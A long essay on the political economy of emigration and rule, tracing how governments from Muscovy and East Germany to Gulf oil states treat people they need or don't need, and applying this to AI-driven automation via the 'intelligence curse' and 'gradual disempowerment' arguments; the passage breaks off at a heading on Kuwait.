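East Germany's government did not try to make the country more attractive in the way Ireland's did. It built the Berlin Wall in 1961 and closed its frontier. Hirschman compared the two responses to how European countries reacted to cheap grain from North America and Russia in the 1870s, when France and Germany raised tariffs and Denmark changed what its farmers produced. The comparison does not explain why one government chose reform and the other built a wall. Irish politicians had to win elections in which the emigrants' families voted, and East German leaders did not, but two cases are too few to show how much this mattered.

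Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, examined a much older case in which the need for people led to force, taking his facts from the Russian historian Vasily Klyuchevsky. Between 1492 and 1595 Moscow spent 50 years at war with Poland-Lithuania or Sweden, while also fighting the Crimean Tatars continuously. Its tax revenue could not support the army this required, so the government gave its military servants land and expected them to live off the peasants who farmed it. The peasants were free to leave, and many did, particularly after the conquest of the Volga from 1552 onwards opened up better soil to the east and south-east.

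Suppose a peasant family can grow 100 sacks of grain on a farm of its own. It will not work for a landlord who leaves it much less than 100, so the landlord gets almost nothing to spend on a horse and weapons. If the government forbids the family to move, the landlord needs to leave it only enough to live on. Russian serfs survived while working for themselves half of the time or less, which suggests the landlord could take about 50 sacks.

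Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all coexist, although any two of them can. Moscow had the land and wanted the landowners, so it took away the peasants' freedom. Taxes gave the state and the remaining villagers another reason to restrict movement. Migration disrupted collection, and because each village owed its taxes jointly, those who stayed had to pay the share of those who had left. The greatest landowners had favoured free movement, since they could offer peasants better terms than smaller landowners could, but Ivan the Terrible and the civil wars that followed broke much of their power. The peasants, who had been free before 1550, were serfs by about 1650.

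Scarce labour does not always lead to serfdom, as Domar himself pointed out. The Black Death made workers much scarcer in England after 1348, yet serfdom did not return. He suggested that the estates that had lost the largest share of their peasants favoured free movement because they wanted to attract peasants from elsewhere, and that this kept landowners from uniting behind a ban. He treated politics as something his model could not predict. Klein and Ogilvie found that economic fundamentals helped shape serfdom in Bohemia, along with political and other factors.

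Domar's account of how serfdom ends bears more directly on automation. As a population grows and land becomes scarce, wages fall towards the bare cost of living, until a free labourer costs hardly more than a serf and gives less trouble. Owning people then brings no advantage, and "they become free provided they stay poor". Serfdom had declined in Western Europe by about 1300, when many people in England and France had little or no land. By the same reasoning, if machines made people's work worthless, their government would have no economic motive to hold them by force and little motive to offer them anything to stay.

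### Prices and bans

Governments have sometimes charged to let people leave, which gives a rough idea of what they thought they were losing. From the early 1960s until 1989, West Germany paid East Germany in goods and hard currency to release political prisoners. The payments came to about 3.4 billion marks for 33,755 prisoners and 215,019 family reunions, according to figures that *Der Freikauf politischer Häftlinge aus der DDR von 1962/63 bis 1990* (Wölbern, 2008) reproduces from an earlier book.

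The total covers both prisoners and families, so it cannot be turned into a price per person. The 1964 figures come closest to giving one, with 884 prisoners, no family reunions and a payment of 37.9 million marks, or about 43,000 marks per prisoner. Dividing the 1965 payment by the number of prisoners gives a similar sum, although that payment also covered 762 family reunions.

East Germany presumably valued keeping a prisoner at no more than the 43,000 marks it accepted for her. Keeping her may even have been a net loss, since the state had to guard and feed her and could expect her to go on causing trouble after her release. The government had walled in its workforce only a few years earlier, so it was holding some people by force while selling others.

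The loss of useful people was still a consideration when East Germany sold prisoners to West Germany. West Germany soon secured the prisoners' right to choose where they went, and of some 4,800 freed by the end of the 1960s, nearly 2,100 were released into East Germany. In an outline for a research project, Wölbern proposed to investigate what the authorities did to persuade prisoners to stay. He left open whether the trade strengthened the regime, by removing opponents and bringing in currency, or weakened it by encouraging others to leave.

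The money also changed how officials behaved. Gedenkbibliothek's *Freikauf politischer Häftlinge 1963-1989* (2003), a report of a talk by the historian Johannes Raschka, describes a prosecutor who told a judge that the length of a defendant's sentence hardly mattered and reminded her that the republic needed foreign currency. About a third of the 370 former prisoners Raschka questioned had counted from the start on being bought out, and some people had chosen prison as a way of emigrating.

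The Soviet Union tried charging the emigrants themselves. On 3 August 1972, visa offices posted lists of fees for people with higher education. The fees ranged from 4,500 to 12,000 roubles depending on the diploma, or between three and ten years' pay for a young engineer earning 100 to 120 roubles a month, according to the Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, a chapter in a history of the Jewish emigration movement. A higher degree added thousands more, and every adult also paid 900 roubles to give up citizenship and obtain a visa.

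Soviet officials presented the fee as repayment for a free education. "We are not in the business of training engineers for Israel," one of them told Time for *Ransom for Soviet Jews?*. The Wende Museum's chapter disputes this explanation. The state could print as many roubles as it liked, and emigrants already forfeited their property and pensions, which the Moscow economist Vladimir Mash valued at more than the fee. Activists believed that the fee was meant to be unpayable, and that the authorities would have added others if people had managed to pay it.

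The Soviet government minded losing graduates more than other people. It let tens of thousands of Jews leave for Israel while making it too expensive for graduates to go. The Reagan Library's *Soviet Emigration Highlights* puts Jewish emigration to Israel at about 14,300 in 1971, 31,300 in 1972 and 34,800 in 1973.

Ukraine badly needed taxpayers and workers as well as soldiers, but it based its wartime exit restrictions on the need for soldiers. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the government barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving the country. Women could leave, and millions of women and children did. In August 2025 the government opened the border to men aged 18 to 22. The army could not draft men under 25, so the change did not release anyone it could call up immediately. The government may also have hoped to keep some future soldiers in the country, because a ban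 that begins at 18 gives parents a reason to send their sons abroad at 17.

Full automation would remove the need for soldiers if it extended to the battlefield, which is a separate forecast from the automation of offices and factories. Ukraine's army uses drones on an enormous scale but still needed men in 2025. Even in peacetime, a government whose army relied on machines might want a reserve of people in case the machines failed. For now, war can lead a government to stop people from leaving even if they pay it no tax.

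### Votes, reputation and territory

An elected government loses a vote when a supporter emigrates, unless the supporter can vote from abroad. Automation would not change this as long as elections still decided who governs. But the protection would be uneven, because a governing party that mistreated only its opponents would lose no votes if they left.

Reputation abroad gave the Soviet government a reason to abandon its education tax. In response to the tax, Senator Henry Jackson formally introduced an amendment on 16 March 1973 that tied trade privileges to free emigration. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wanted a trade agreement with the United States. On 20 March he complained to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that the tax was endangering his visit to Washington, and said that they could either make money from it or carry out their planned policy towards the Americans.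 By 22 March a Soviet journalist with Kremlin connections had reported that officials would stop collecting the tax, though the law would remain, according to JTA's *Victor Louis Says USSR Will No Longer Implement Head Tax* (1973).

The Soviet government also defended its record. A message that Henry Kissinger read out at a White House meeting claimed that 95.5 per cent of those who asked to go to Israel in 1972 had received permission, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. But Jews whose applications had been refused said they lost their jobs and lived under threat of arrest.

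In this case, people who had not yet left put pressure on their government through a foreign legislature that was ready to make trade more expensive. This pressure hardly depended on their value as workers or taxpayers, so automation would leave it largely intact as long as the government still wanted something from abroad and other governments still cared how it treated people. A state whose machines could produce nearly everything it needed would have less to lose from a trade sanction.

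The effect of emigration on a government's hold on territory is harder to assess. People who live on land farm it, pay for its roads, and can be called on to defend it. An emptied border province is easier for a neighbour to occupy or claim, and filling one region can drain another, as happened after Moscow conquered the Volga. Machines could take over the farming and much of the guarding, which would weaken this reason for wanting people but might not remove it, because a government may still support its claim to a territory by pointing to inhabitants who consider themselves its citizens.

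### What a government gains

Remittances, the money that emigrants send home, bring in foreign currency and support families who might otherwise need public help. They also affect politics at home by changing how much those families depend on the government. They give the government a reason to want people to leave, provided they find work abroad. Full automation everywhere would end most remittances, because only emigrants with income other than wages, from property or a generous host state, could still send money.

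The other gain is the money saved when people no longer need schools, hospitals or pensions, which depends heavily on their age. A government that has paid for an engineer's education loses her taxes if she leaves when she starts work, while it saves money when a pensioner leaves, unless it has to keep paying the pension abroad. Automation would not remove this gain and would probably increase it, because people without wages need more support. Some spending does not fall when people leave, since a railway or an army costs about the same for nine million people as for ten.

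### A thought experiment: a state that lives on machines

Suppose a state has 10 million residents and draws 100 billion a year from automated capital, meaning machines and the companies that own them. It spends 8,000 a year on each resident, or 80 billion, which leaves 20 billion for whatever its rulers want.

If a million people leave and own none of the capital, revenue stays at 100 billion and spending falls from 80 billion to 72 billion, so the state has 28 billion left over. Even if half of its spending were on things like railways, whose cost does not fall with the population, it would still save 4 billion. Each resident has a negative L, so a million of them threatening to leave would put no financial pressure on the government.

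Those who stay could gain as well. If the government kept its 20 billion and shared out what it had saved, it could spend about 8,889 on each of the remaining nine million. Voters in such a state would have a financial reason to welcome emigration, so elections might do little to make a government regret losing people.

If a state instead raised the same 100 billion by taxing its people's work, at an average of 10,000 per resident, it would lose 10 billion in revenue and save 8 billion when a million people left, for a net loss of 2 billion. The two states treat their people equally well, but only the one that taxes work has a financial reason to keep them.

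Now suppose that the residents of the automated state own its capital in equal shares, and that the state raises its 100 billion by taxing the income from that capital. Each person's share yields 10,000 a year in tax. If people who leave can take their shares with them, and the machines those shares represent are moved abroad too, the departure of a million people has the same effect as in the state that taxes work.

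| Billions a year | Revenue | Spending | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| A million leave and own no capital | 100 | 72 | 28 |
| A million leave and take a tenth of the capital | 90 | 72 | 18 |

The government now loses 2 billion a year. It would break even if the leavers took capital that brought in 8,000 a head, and would still gain if they took less. If 1,000 people own half of the capital, their departure costs the state 50 billion and saves it 8 million. The remaining residents each own capital that brings in about 5,000, less than the 8,000 the state spends on each of them, so it would gain if any of them left.

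This result depends on whether the emigrants can take their capital with them. Someone who emigrates with shares in a mine or a power station leaves the mine or power station behind, and the state can go on taxing its profits or seize it. Revenue then stays at 100 billion, and the government is as well off as if the million emigrants had owned nothing. If the government can seize the shares before their owners leave, it ends up with 28 billion, compared with 20 billion if it treats the owners well. Ownership protects people in this example only if they can move their capital out faster than the government can take it.

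## Governments that live on oil, and the forecast for governments that live on AI

No government gets most of its income from AI yet, but several live largely on oil. Political scientists call them rentier states because most of their income is rent, which is money earned by owning something such as an oilfield, and little comes from taxing people's work. If governments stop caring whether people leave once they no longer need their work, this should already be visible in rentier states. Writers who forecast how AI will change governments also take much of their evidence from these states.

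Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. The curse is also political, because rulers escape control by their people. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens 2013) describes the usual explanation, which is based on taxes. A ruler who needs taxes has to get people to pay them, and may have to give them a say in policy in return. Oil lets him manage without their money, and people who pay little tax have less reason to ask how he spends the oil money. He can also use it to buy off discontent or suppress it.

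### Why reliance on oil matters more than having it

In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, oil can make a government less restrained only by lowering L, the value of keeping a resident relative to what the government could take from her. Discovering oil does not directly lower L. If a worker paid 21,000 a year in tax before the discovery and her tax rate stays the same, the government still loses 21,000 a year when she emigrates.

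Losing taxpayers may matter less to a ruler who has oil revenue. Suppose a ruler must pay his army and officials 80 a year to stay in power, and collects 100 in taxes. If a quarter of his taxpayers leave, his revenue falls to 75, he can no longer pay everyone, and he could lose power. If he also receives 60 a year from oil, the same departures reduce his revenue from 160 to 135, and he still has 55 left after paying his army and officials.

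Oil protects him this way only if his commitments do not grow with his income. If he spends the boom on a larger army and more public jobs, and now has to pay out 150 a year, losing 25 in taxes leaves him 15 short. So a ruler with plenty of oil can still need his taxpayers. Over time, though, he may cut taxes because he can afford to, or neglect every industry except oil. Each resident then pays him less, and L falls.

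Canada produces more oil than Kuwait, but its federal government gets most of its money from taxes on incomes and spending, so it loses revenue when taxpayers leave, much as Germany's does. Unexploited resources do even less to make a ruler independent of his people. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and political power, put the untapped minerals of the Democratic Republic of Congo at more than 24 trillion dollars, but the government can't use that wealth to pay soldiers until someone mines and sells the minerals.

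### Limits that came before the oil

Two governments that rely on natural resources to a similar degree can treat their people very differently. Mining supplies about a third of the Congolese state's revenue, and oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's. Yet nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than 2.15 dollars a day in 2024, while Norway's public investment fund holds more than 300,000 dollars for every resident.

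Wiens explains such differences by what limited the ruler before the money arrived. He adds to Clark and colleagues' model the number of supporters a ruler needs. A ruler who depends on a few generals or relatives can keep them loyal cheaply, with monopolies, public jobs and opportunities for corruption. A ruler who depends on millions of voters cannot give each of them a monopoly, so providing things that benefit everyone is more efficient. Supporters have more influence if they can back a rival without harming themselves. This is mostly what Wiens means by an exit threat, so his argument applies only indirectly to people who emigrate.

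Like Clark and colleagues, Wiens thinks that limits a ruler accepted while he needed people's cooperation can outlast the need. If parliaments, courts and auditors controlled public money before the country came to rely on oil, they go on to control the oil money, but a ruler who already lives on oil has little reason to accept new limits. Wiens therefore expects resource income to preserve whichever kind of government is already in place. He thinks it is futile to tell an unaccountable ruler to let citizens oversee his oil sales, because the ruler himself would have to agree. He recommends making rulers less reliant on resource revenue.

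Norway fits this account. Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that when Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable bureaucracy and little corruption. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

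Norway, however, still needs its people's work because it taxes their earnings as well as its oil, so the treasury loses considerable revenue when an engineer emigrates. This need may be part of the reason Norway is governed well, along with its institutions, but the Norwegian case alone isn't enough to separate their effects.

### Venezuela

Venezuela relied on oil for decades before lasting elections began in 1958. On Wiens's account it was unlikely to become a stable democracy, yet it held competitive elections for about forty years. Hugo Chávez, who took office in 1999, and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, then removed most of the limits on presidential power.

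Close to eight million people, about a quarter of the population, have left Venezuela since about 2015. Most left during an economic collapse in which the currency lost nearly all its value and food and medicine ran short. Oil earned nearly all the country's foreign currency, and the government probably lost little income tax when people left, because inflation had made most wages almost worthless.

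Venezuela did lose skills. After a strike at the state oil company in 2002 and 2003, Chávez dismissed about 18,000 of its employees, and many of its engineers found work abroad. The country's oil output fell from about three million barrels a day in the late 1990s to less than half a million in mid-2020. Lack of investment, poor maintenance and American sanctions also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to lost staff. But the government still needed skilled workers to produce the oil it lived on.

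Maduro did not respond to the departures by restoring free elections. From 2019 he tolerated the use of dollars and relaxed price controls, though hyperinflation and sanctions were reason enough to do so even without emigration. Only about 69,000 of the millions of Venezuelans abroad were on the electoral roll for the presidential election of July 2024. Maduro claimed victory, although the opposition published tally sheets showing that he had lost. In January 2026 American forces captured him in Caracas and flew him to New York, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over.

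The emigration of a quarter of the population thus did not make the government reform, which is what the argument about oil states would predict. This supports the argument only weakly, because a government that had ruined its economy might have been unable to offer people enough to keep them at home, even if it had wanted to.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oil states also differ greatly in how they treat people who stay. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, begin with two conflicting accounts. In rentier state theory, rulers use oil money to keep people quiet with generous welfare. In formal models of oil-rich states, rulers neglect their people because a small elite can enrich itself without a healthy domestic economy. Oman fits rentier state theory, and Equatorial Guinea fits the formal models.

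| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person a year, 1995–2014 | slightly above $8,000 | slightly above $8,000 |
| Early deaths per 1,000 live births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Early deaths per 1,000 live births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average for comparison | 32 | 89 |

The figures measure child mortality in Oman and infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea, so comparing each country with its own region is safer than comparing the two directly. Sultan Qaboos, who ruled Oman from 1970 to 2020, expanded public services rapidly. In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang's small circle kept the oil money, and most people remained in abject poverty.

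Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, so tax revenue cannot explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog attribute it to the dangers each ruler saw to his own survival. They expect oil-rich rulers to share little unless a threat of revolt makes sharing necessary. Qaboos came to power during a rebellion in Dhofar, in southern Oman, and so had an urgent reason to win people over. On their account, Omanis were protected by the damage they could do by staying and fighting.

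Oman and Equatorial Guinea are less comparable than their equal incomes suggest. Oman has exported oil since 1967, whereas Equatorial Guinea earned little from it until the 1990s, so Qaboos had about 25 more years to build clinics. The average for 1995 to 2014 does not reflect that head start. However, Eibl and Hertog find the same pattern in most of the Gulf monarchies, so their explanation does not rest on this pair alone.

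A threat of revolt can also make a ruler more brutal. In a 2002 model by the political scientist Leonard Wantchekon, as Wiens summarises it, a ruler uses resource money to buy political support when armed rebellion is unlikely and to fund repression when it is likely. Together, Wantchekon's model and the case of Oman suggest that a ruler facing revolt will spend money in response, but leave open whether he will spend it on hospitals or on police.

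Drago and Laine doubt that threats of revolt would protect people under an autocracy that lived on AI. They argue that a ruler who makes concessions out of fear still has no lasting interest in his people and could return to repression later. They also expect that AI would help such a ruler detect nearly all threats early and that cheap autonomous drones would defeat an armed uprising. Oman gives some reason to question the first argument, because its child mortality was still falling decades after the Dhofar rebellion ended in the mid-1970s. The second argument is stronger, because surveillance and drones would remove the danger that gave Qaboos a reason to be generous.

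Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75 per cent of its state revenue from oil, is a rentier state that has started to need more of its people. Its government is trying to build other industries, and Drago and Laine find it unsurprising that it has started to reform its treatment of women at the same time. Until 2019, a Saudi woman needed a male guardian's permission to travel abroad. The government then dropped the requirement for women aged 21 and over, so in this case restrictions on leaving eased as the need for people's work grew. Muscovy's rulers, by contrast, responded to their need for peasants by tying them to the land.

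### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine expect artificial general intelligence to put governments and large companies in the position of oil-rich rulers. The AI company OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring them taxes or profits, and can threaten their hold on power through votes or revolt. The "intelligence curse" is the loss of the first reason once machines do the work.

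Companies would first stop hiring junior staff, then replace the junior staff they had, and later replace managers as AI improved. Wages would fall, and taxes on companies that make or use AI would supply a growing share of government revenue. Schools, public health and unemployment benefits would then no longer pay for themselves by producing better workers. Drago and Laine respond to the common objection that people will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching. Parents may well want human teachers, they say, but governments would no longer have an economic reason to pay for schools.

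They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. A government that lives on oil still needs soldiers, officials and drillers, but AI and robots could replace all of them. Oil also runs out or falls out of use, so Saudi Arabia has a reason to prepare for doing without it. A government living on AI would have much less reason to develop its people's skills as insurance.

Competition between states could stop even a well-meaning government from taxing AI companies heavily to support its people, because it might fall behind rivals that spent the money on data centres and better models. Drago and Laine take a historical parallel from the political scientists McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small class of chariot-riding warriors could have bronze weapons, and that class dominated. Iron made it possible to arm large parts of the population, and power and wealth became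 less concentrated. To survive, states had to adopt whichever arrangement won battles, whether or not it was good for their people.

Drago and Laine write that the curse is taking hold when a government's sources of revenue look more like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or Congo than like the OECD average. This test can mislead, since Ireland already draws a large share of its revenue from foreign multinationals and its workers have not become unnecessary.

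Most of what Drago and Laine write about leaving concerns companies. Silicon Valley firms have paid for meals, laundry and pool tables partly because dissatisfied engineers could move to a competitor. This is exit as Hirschman first described it in 1970, and the intelligence curse would end it by making the engineers replaceable. When they discuss what protects citizens from governments, Drago and Laine write about taxes, votes and revolt. They mention migration in a note about the receiving countries, where they expect fewer openings for immigrants because countries admit them mainly for their work.

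In the tax game, falling earnings alone did not give a government a reason to mistreat its people. Drago and Laine argue that competition with other states gives it one, because every dollar it spends on its people is a dollar it could spend on competing. They do not think this outcome is inevitable. They want developers to build technology that keeps human work valuable and gives ordinary people control of AI systems, and they want democratic institutions strengthened before governments stop needing people. Without such changes, the best result they foresee is a society like Norway, but richer and more unequal, in which people live well but nobody without inherited capital can change very much.

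### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument, covering culture and the economy as well as the state. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because economies, armies and bureaucracies cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has yet lacked it.

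Governments need their people in three ways. Citizens pay taxes. They staff the police and the army, which can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. They also write, interpret and enforce the law, often using their own judgement. Rentier states are an existing example of governments that have become more independent of their citizens, though they lack only the tie of taxation, whereas AI could weaken all three.

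No one would need to plan this. Governments would automate their offices to save money and their armies to keep up with rival states. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which crime falls and public services improve, but people's votes have less and less influence on what the state does. In the worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, the state pursues its own survival and power and treats people as an inconvenience or a threat.

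They also see a danger in the most common remedy, taxing AI profits and distributing the money. People who live on payments from the state depend on it more than it depends on them, so redistribution could solve poverty while worsening their loss of political influence. Residents of the imagined state funded by machines would have little to bargain with if it threatened to stop paying them.

Kulveit and colleagues' account of the state covers elections, protest, revolt and officials who refuse orders as checks on government. It does not include emigration, although their reasoning easily extends to it.

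### The rich as the ones who leave

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) comes closer to explaining why a ruler would mind emigration. He observes that a nation's production, innovation and military power have always depended on the size, health and skill of its population. AI and humanoid robots could break this link, and elites would then have no material interest in other people's welfare. He describes this as a worst case and says better outcomes are possible.

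Carvalho is concerned mostly with rich people and companies leaving. He argues that top earners and corporations have become harder to tax because they move across borders, and he expects AI companies to move their profits to tax havens. He also describes how a state could lose most of its tax revenue without anyone moving. A rich family today might own a car factory, sell the cars and spend the profits on food, cooks and gardeners. The state taxes the company, its workers and the family's purchases. If the factory instead made robots that grew the family's food and kept its house, the family would buy and sell very little, and the state would have hardly anything to tax.

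He contrasts this with a feudal estate. A medieval lord could not grow his own food or manage his land alone, so he lived among stewards, clerks, butchers and blacksmiths, and owed them protection in return for their work. A family served by machines would need none of these people and could cut itself off from them. In Hirschman's terms, the powerful would be leaving everyone else, so other people's threats to leave would have little effect on them.

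Carvalho's proposals do not rely on elites needing people. He would choose some legislators by lot from the whole population, making it harder for a small elite connected to the AI companies to dominate politics. He also wants competition authorities to limit how much of the economy any one person or firm controls, and democracies outside the United States to build their own AI systems.

### If people keep their jobs

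All three works assume that machines will replace most human work. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay that makes a similar argument about political power, also considers the possibility that people will keep working. The economist Alex Imas expects employment to move into work where the human being is part of what customers pay for, such as nursing, teaching, therapy and cooking for private households. The essay argues that people would still lose most of their power. A strike by lorry drivers can bring a country to a halt, but a strike by fitness instructors and personal chefs disrupts hardly anything.

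This holds for strikes but much less for emigration. When someone emigrates, the treasury loses the tax she paid, whatever her job, so losing a chef costs it as much as losing a lorry driver on the same salary. In an economy like the one Imas describes, a government that still relied on wage taxes might therefore have reason to worry about emigration long after it had stopped worrying about strikes.

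How much reason a government has to care whether its chefs emigrate depends on who pays them. If their customers are mostly owners of machines, an owner whose chef leaves can hire another or spend the money on something else. The government can tax the owner either way, so it loses less than the chef paid in tax. If the customers are other workers, who spend their wages on one another's services, each departure removes both an earner and a customer.

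According to the essay, democracies might remain democratic out of habit after they no longer needed their voters, but this arrangement would be fragile. Norway provides some evidence that such habits can last. It has kept its democratic institutions through half a century of oil wealth, though it has always needed its workers.

### Where the comparison with oil fails

A government that controls an oilfield can treat its people badly without any risk that the oil will move to a better-governed country. AI also depends partly on fixed assets, such as data centres and power stations, but the models are files that can be moved abroad, and the profits can move even more easily. Carvalho describes how an AI company could place its patents and other intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its subsidiaries elsewhere so much to use them that those subsidiaries showed little profit to tax.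 A government that lived on taxes from such a company would have good reason to worry about the company leaving, so the company would gain leverage over the government while the people lost it.

Many governments would not become rentiers. Carvalho expects the income from AI to go mainly to the United States and China, while other countries lose revenue from taxes on work without gaining much to replace it. Such a government would resemble an oil state whose oil had run out. It would have no economic reason to keep most of its people, but it might still need their cooperation because it would have little money for an army of machines to control them.

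AI might also be so cheap that no company earns large profits from it. Competition would then pass most of the gains to users through lower prices, and governments would have less rent to collect. Carvalho took this possibility more seriously after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable and inexpensive model in January 2025. He thinks cheap AI would reduce the concentration of economic power, but that owners of capital could still do without workers.

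Oil states mostly sell their oil abroad, so their rulers do not need customers at home. AI companies also sell at home, to firms whose customers include ordinary households, so they might want those households to have money. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people for long. Companies could trade energy, land, chips and robots with one another and with governments, and an economy could grow by serving states and rich owners while most people bought little.

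Rentier states are also a poor guide to what happens when nobody's work is needed. The Gulf monarchies employ millions of foreigners to build, drive, clean and nurse. Their governments can afford to pay citizens to stay quiet partly because these foreigners do the work, often on terms that make it hard to change employers. Machines could replace the foreign workers first, and citizens might notice little difference, since their governments have not relied on citizens' labour for decades.

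The most hopeful difference from oil states is that many of the countries likely to earn money from AI are already democracies. If Wiens's argument about oil also applies to AI, their courts, parliaments and elections should survive the new income and control how governments spend it. Autocracies such as China would also keep their existing institutions, with less reason than before to loosen them. But oil only gave governments money. AI could also replace the officials who carry out a parliament's decisions and the soldiers who might refuse to act against it, so Norway's experience with oil doesn't show how well a democracy would withstand AI.

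Timor-Leste may be the closest example of a democracy that lives on resource rent. Since independence in 2002 it has held competitive elections and changed governments peacefully, while offshore oil and gas have paid for most of its budget. The government has sent thousands of people to work temporarily in Australia and South Korea, and has not tried to keep its people at home. Voters still decide who spends the oil money, although the government gets little of its revenue from them.

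## Rulers who wanted their people to go

Timor-Leste's government has little financial reason to mind when people leave. Other rulers have wanted people to leave, and have paid their fares, put them on planes or cancelled their citizenship. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, L is the value a government gets from a citizen's loyalty, and for these residents it is negative. If one of them threatens to leave, the government may offer to pay the fare.

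She may still be able to bargain by refusing to leave, if removing her by force is expensive enough. The resident in the earlier example was worth 4 to the government and cost it 6, so, leaving her land aside, it gains 2 if she goes. Suppose she would need a payment of 1 to live as well abroad as at home. If the government cannot make her leave, the two can agree on any sum between 1 and 2. If it can remove her by force for 0.5, it has no reason to pay her 1, and she may lose her home and receive nothing.

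### The Highlands while landlords needed tenants

Landowners in the Scottish Highlands opposed their tenants' emigration around 1800, but around 1850 they were paying for tenants to leave. They were not a government, but they controlled the land their tenants lived on, and most tenants had no lease to protect them.

After the army defeated the last Jacobite rising at Culloden in 1746, Parliament abolished the clan chiefs' private courts, and the chiefs gradually became commercial landlords. They still needed men, because a landowner who raised recruits for a new regiment gained army commissions for his relatives and favour in London. Landowners often promised land to families whose sons enlisted.

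On the west coast and in the Hebrides, landlords also needed people to make kelp, the ash of burnt seaweed, which manufacturers used in soap and glass. Workers cut, dried and burned some twenty tons of wet weed for each ton of ash. A ton sold for about £2 in the middle of the eighteenth century and about £20 around 1810, when war had cut off the rival supply of Spanish soda ash. To keep a workforce on the shore, many landlords divided the land into crofts too small to support a family, so that tenants had to earn their rent by making kelp. At the same time they drove people out of the inland glens to let the land to sheep farmers, but tried to keep those people on the estate.

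Many people preferred to leave altogether, and emigration to North America surged in 1770–75, 1790–93 and 1801–03. In May 1786 the Highland Society, a body of landowners and their allies, heard that 500 people were preparing to go from the Glengarry estates alone.

The Society later claimed credit for the Passenger Vessels Act, which became law on 24 June 1803. The Act limited how many passengers a ship could carry for its size and set standards for food and hygiene. The fare to Canada rose from £3 or £4 to £10 or more in some cases, according to Akarinohon's *Passenger Vessels Act 1803*, an encyclopedia entry. Families with savings could still go, but the passage became too expensive for many others.

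Lord Selkirk attacked the Act in an 1805 book, reproduced in Electric Scotland's *On Emigration and the State of the Highlands*. He accepted that the Society meant well but called its recommended measures "inconsistent with every principle of justice". He thought some of its neighbours had less honourable motives. In another passage on Electric Scotland, he explained that kelp made up much of the value of some properties, giving their owners a direct financial interest in the question. Selkirk had an interest too, since he took about 800 Highlanders to Prince Edward Island in the summer of 1803.

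The state had its own reason to keep Highlanders at home, because Britain had gone back to war with France in May. Parliament also approved a canal across the Highlands that year. The engineer Thomas Telford, who had surveyed the region for the government, recommended public works partly because the wages would persuade people to stay. Highlanders thus gained some paid work because they might emigrate, just as the Act made emigrating harder for the poor.

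### The Highlands after the kelp trade

Spanish soda ash returned with peace after 1815, and in the 1820s the government cut the duties that had protected kelp. By the early 1830s kelp sold for less than £5 a ton. The people landlords had gathered on the shore were still there, with more children and less money for rent. Some landowners asked Parliament to help pay for the emigration they had recently tried to stop.

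An early example is the island of Rum, whose owner, Maclean of Coll, sent about 300 people to Nova Scotia in 1826. His agent told a parliamentary committee that the passage cost £5 14s for each adult, and that the island's rent had risen from about £300 a year from its tenants to about £800 from a single sheep farmer. Even at the adult fare for everyone, the passages would have cost about £1,700, which the extra rent would cover in less than four years.

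Potato blight reached the Highlands in 1846 and returned for about a decade. Up to 200,000 people were at serious risk, though relief from charities, landlords and the government kept deaths far below those in Ireland. Landlords had to help feed tenants who could not pay rent. They also feared that Parliament would make them support every able-bodied person without work. In 1851 Parliament began lending landowners money to help their tenants emigrate.

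Colonel John Gordon of Cluny, who owned South Uist, Benbecula and Barra, shipped nearly 3,000 people to Canada between 1848 and 1851, many of them destitute when they landed. Witnesses described men hunting down and tying up people who tried to escape the ships. Sir James Matheson, who had made a fortune trading opium in China, sent more than 2,300 people from Lewis in the early 1850s. The Highland and Island Emigration Society, a charity, helped about 5,000 more reach Australia between 1852 and 1857. It asked landlords for a third of the cost. In all, landlords and the Society assisted roughly 16,000 people.

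The landlords did not want everyone to go. Matheson's manager went through the rent books and picked out families who were well behind with their payments. A crofter who paid his rent could still cost the landlord money by leaving, even though the landlord was glad to see his indebted neighbours go.

Historians disagree about how much choice the emigrants had and what motivated the landlords. John Prebble's popular history of 1963 described chiefs betraying the clansmen who had trusted them. Eric Richards gave more weight to a growing population on poor land and to landlords' debts, which forced many old families to sell their estates. J. M. Bumsted argued that most of those who left before 1815 did so willingly, often with some money, and against their landlords' wishes. T. M. Devine found that during the famine years landlords often backed an offer of passage with a threat of eviction,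 so accepting it was hardly voluntary.

Bumsted and Devine can both be right, because they describe different decades. The same class of landlords resisted emigration when kelp was profitable and paid for it after the profits had gone, which is the strongest evidence for a financial motive. Kindness may also have played a part, since some who paid for passages probably believed that their tenants would live better in Canada, as some tenants did.

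### Kuwait's withdrawals of citizenship

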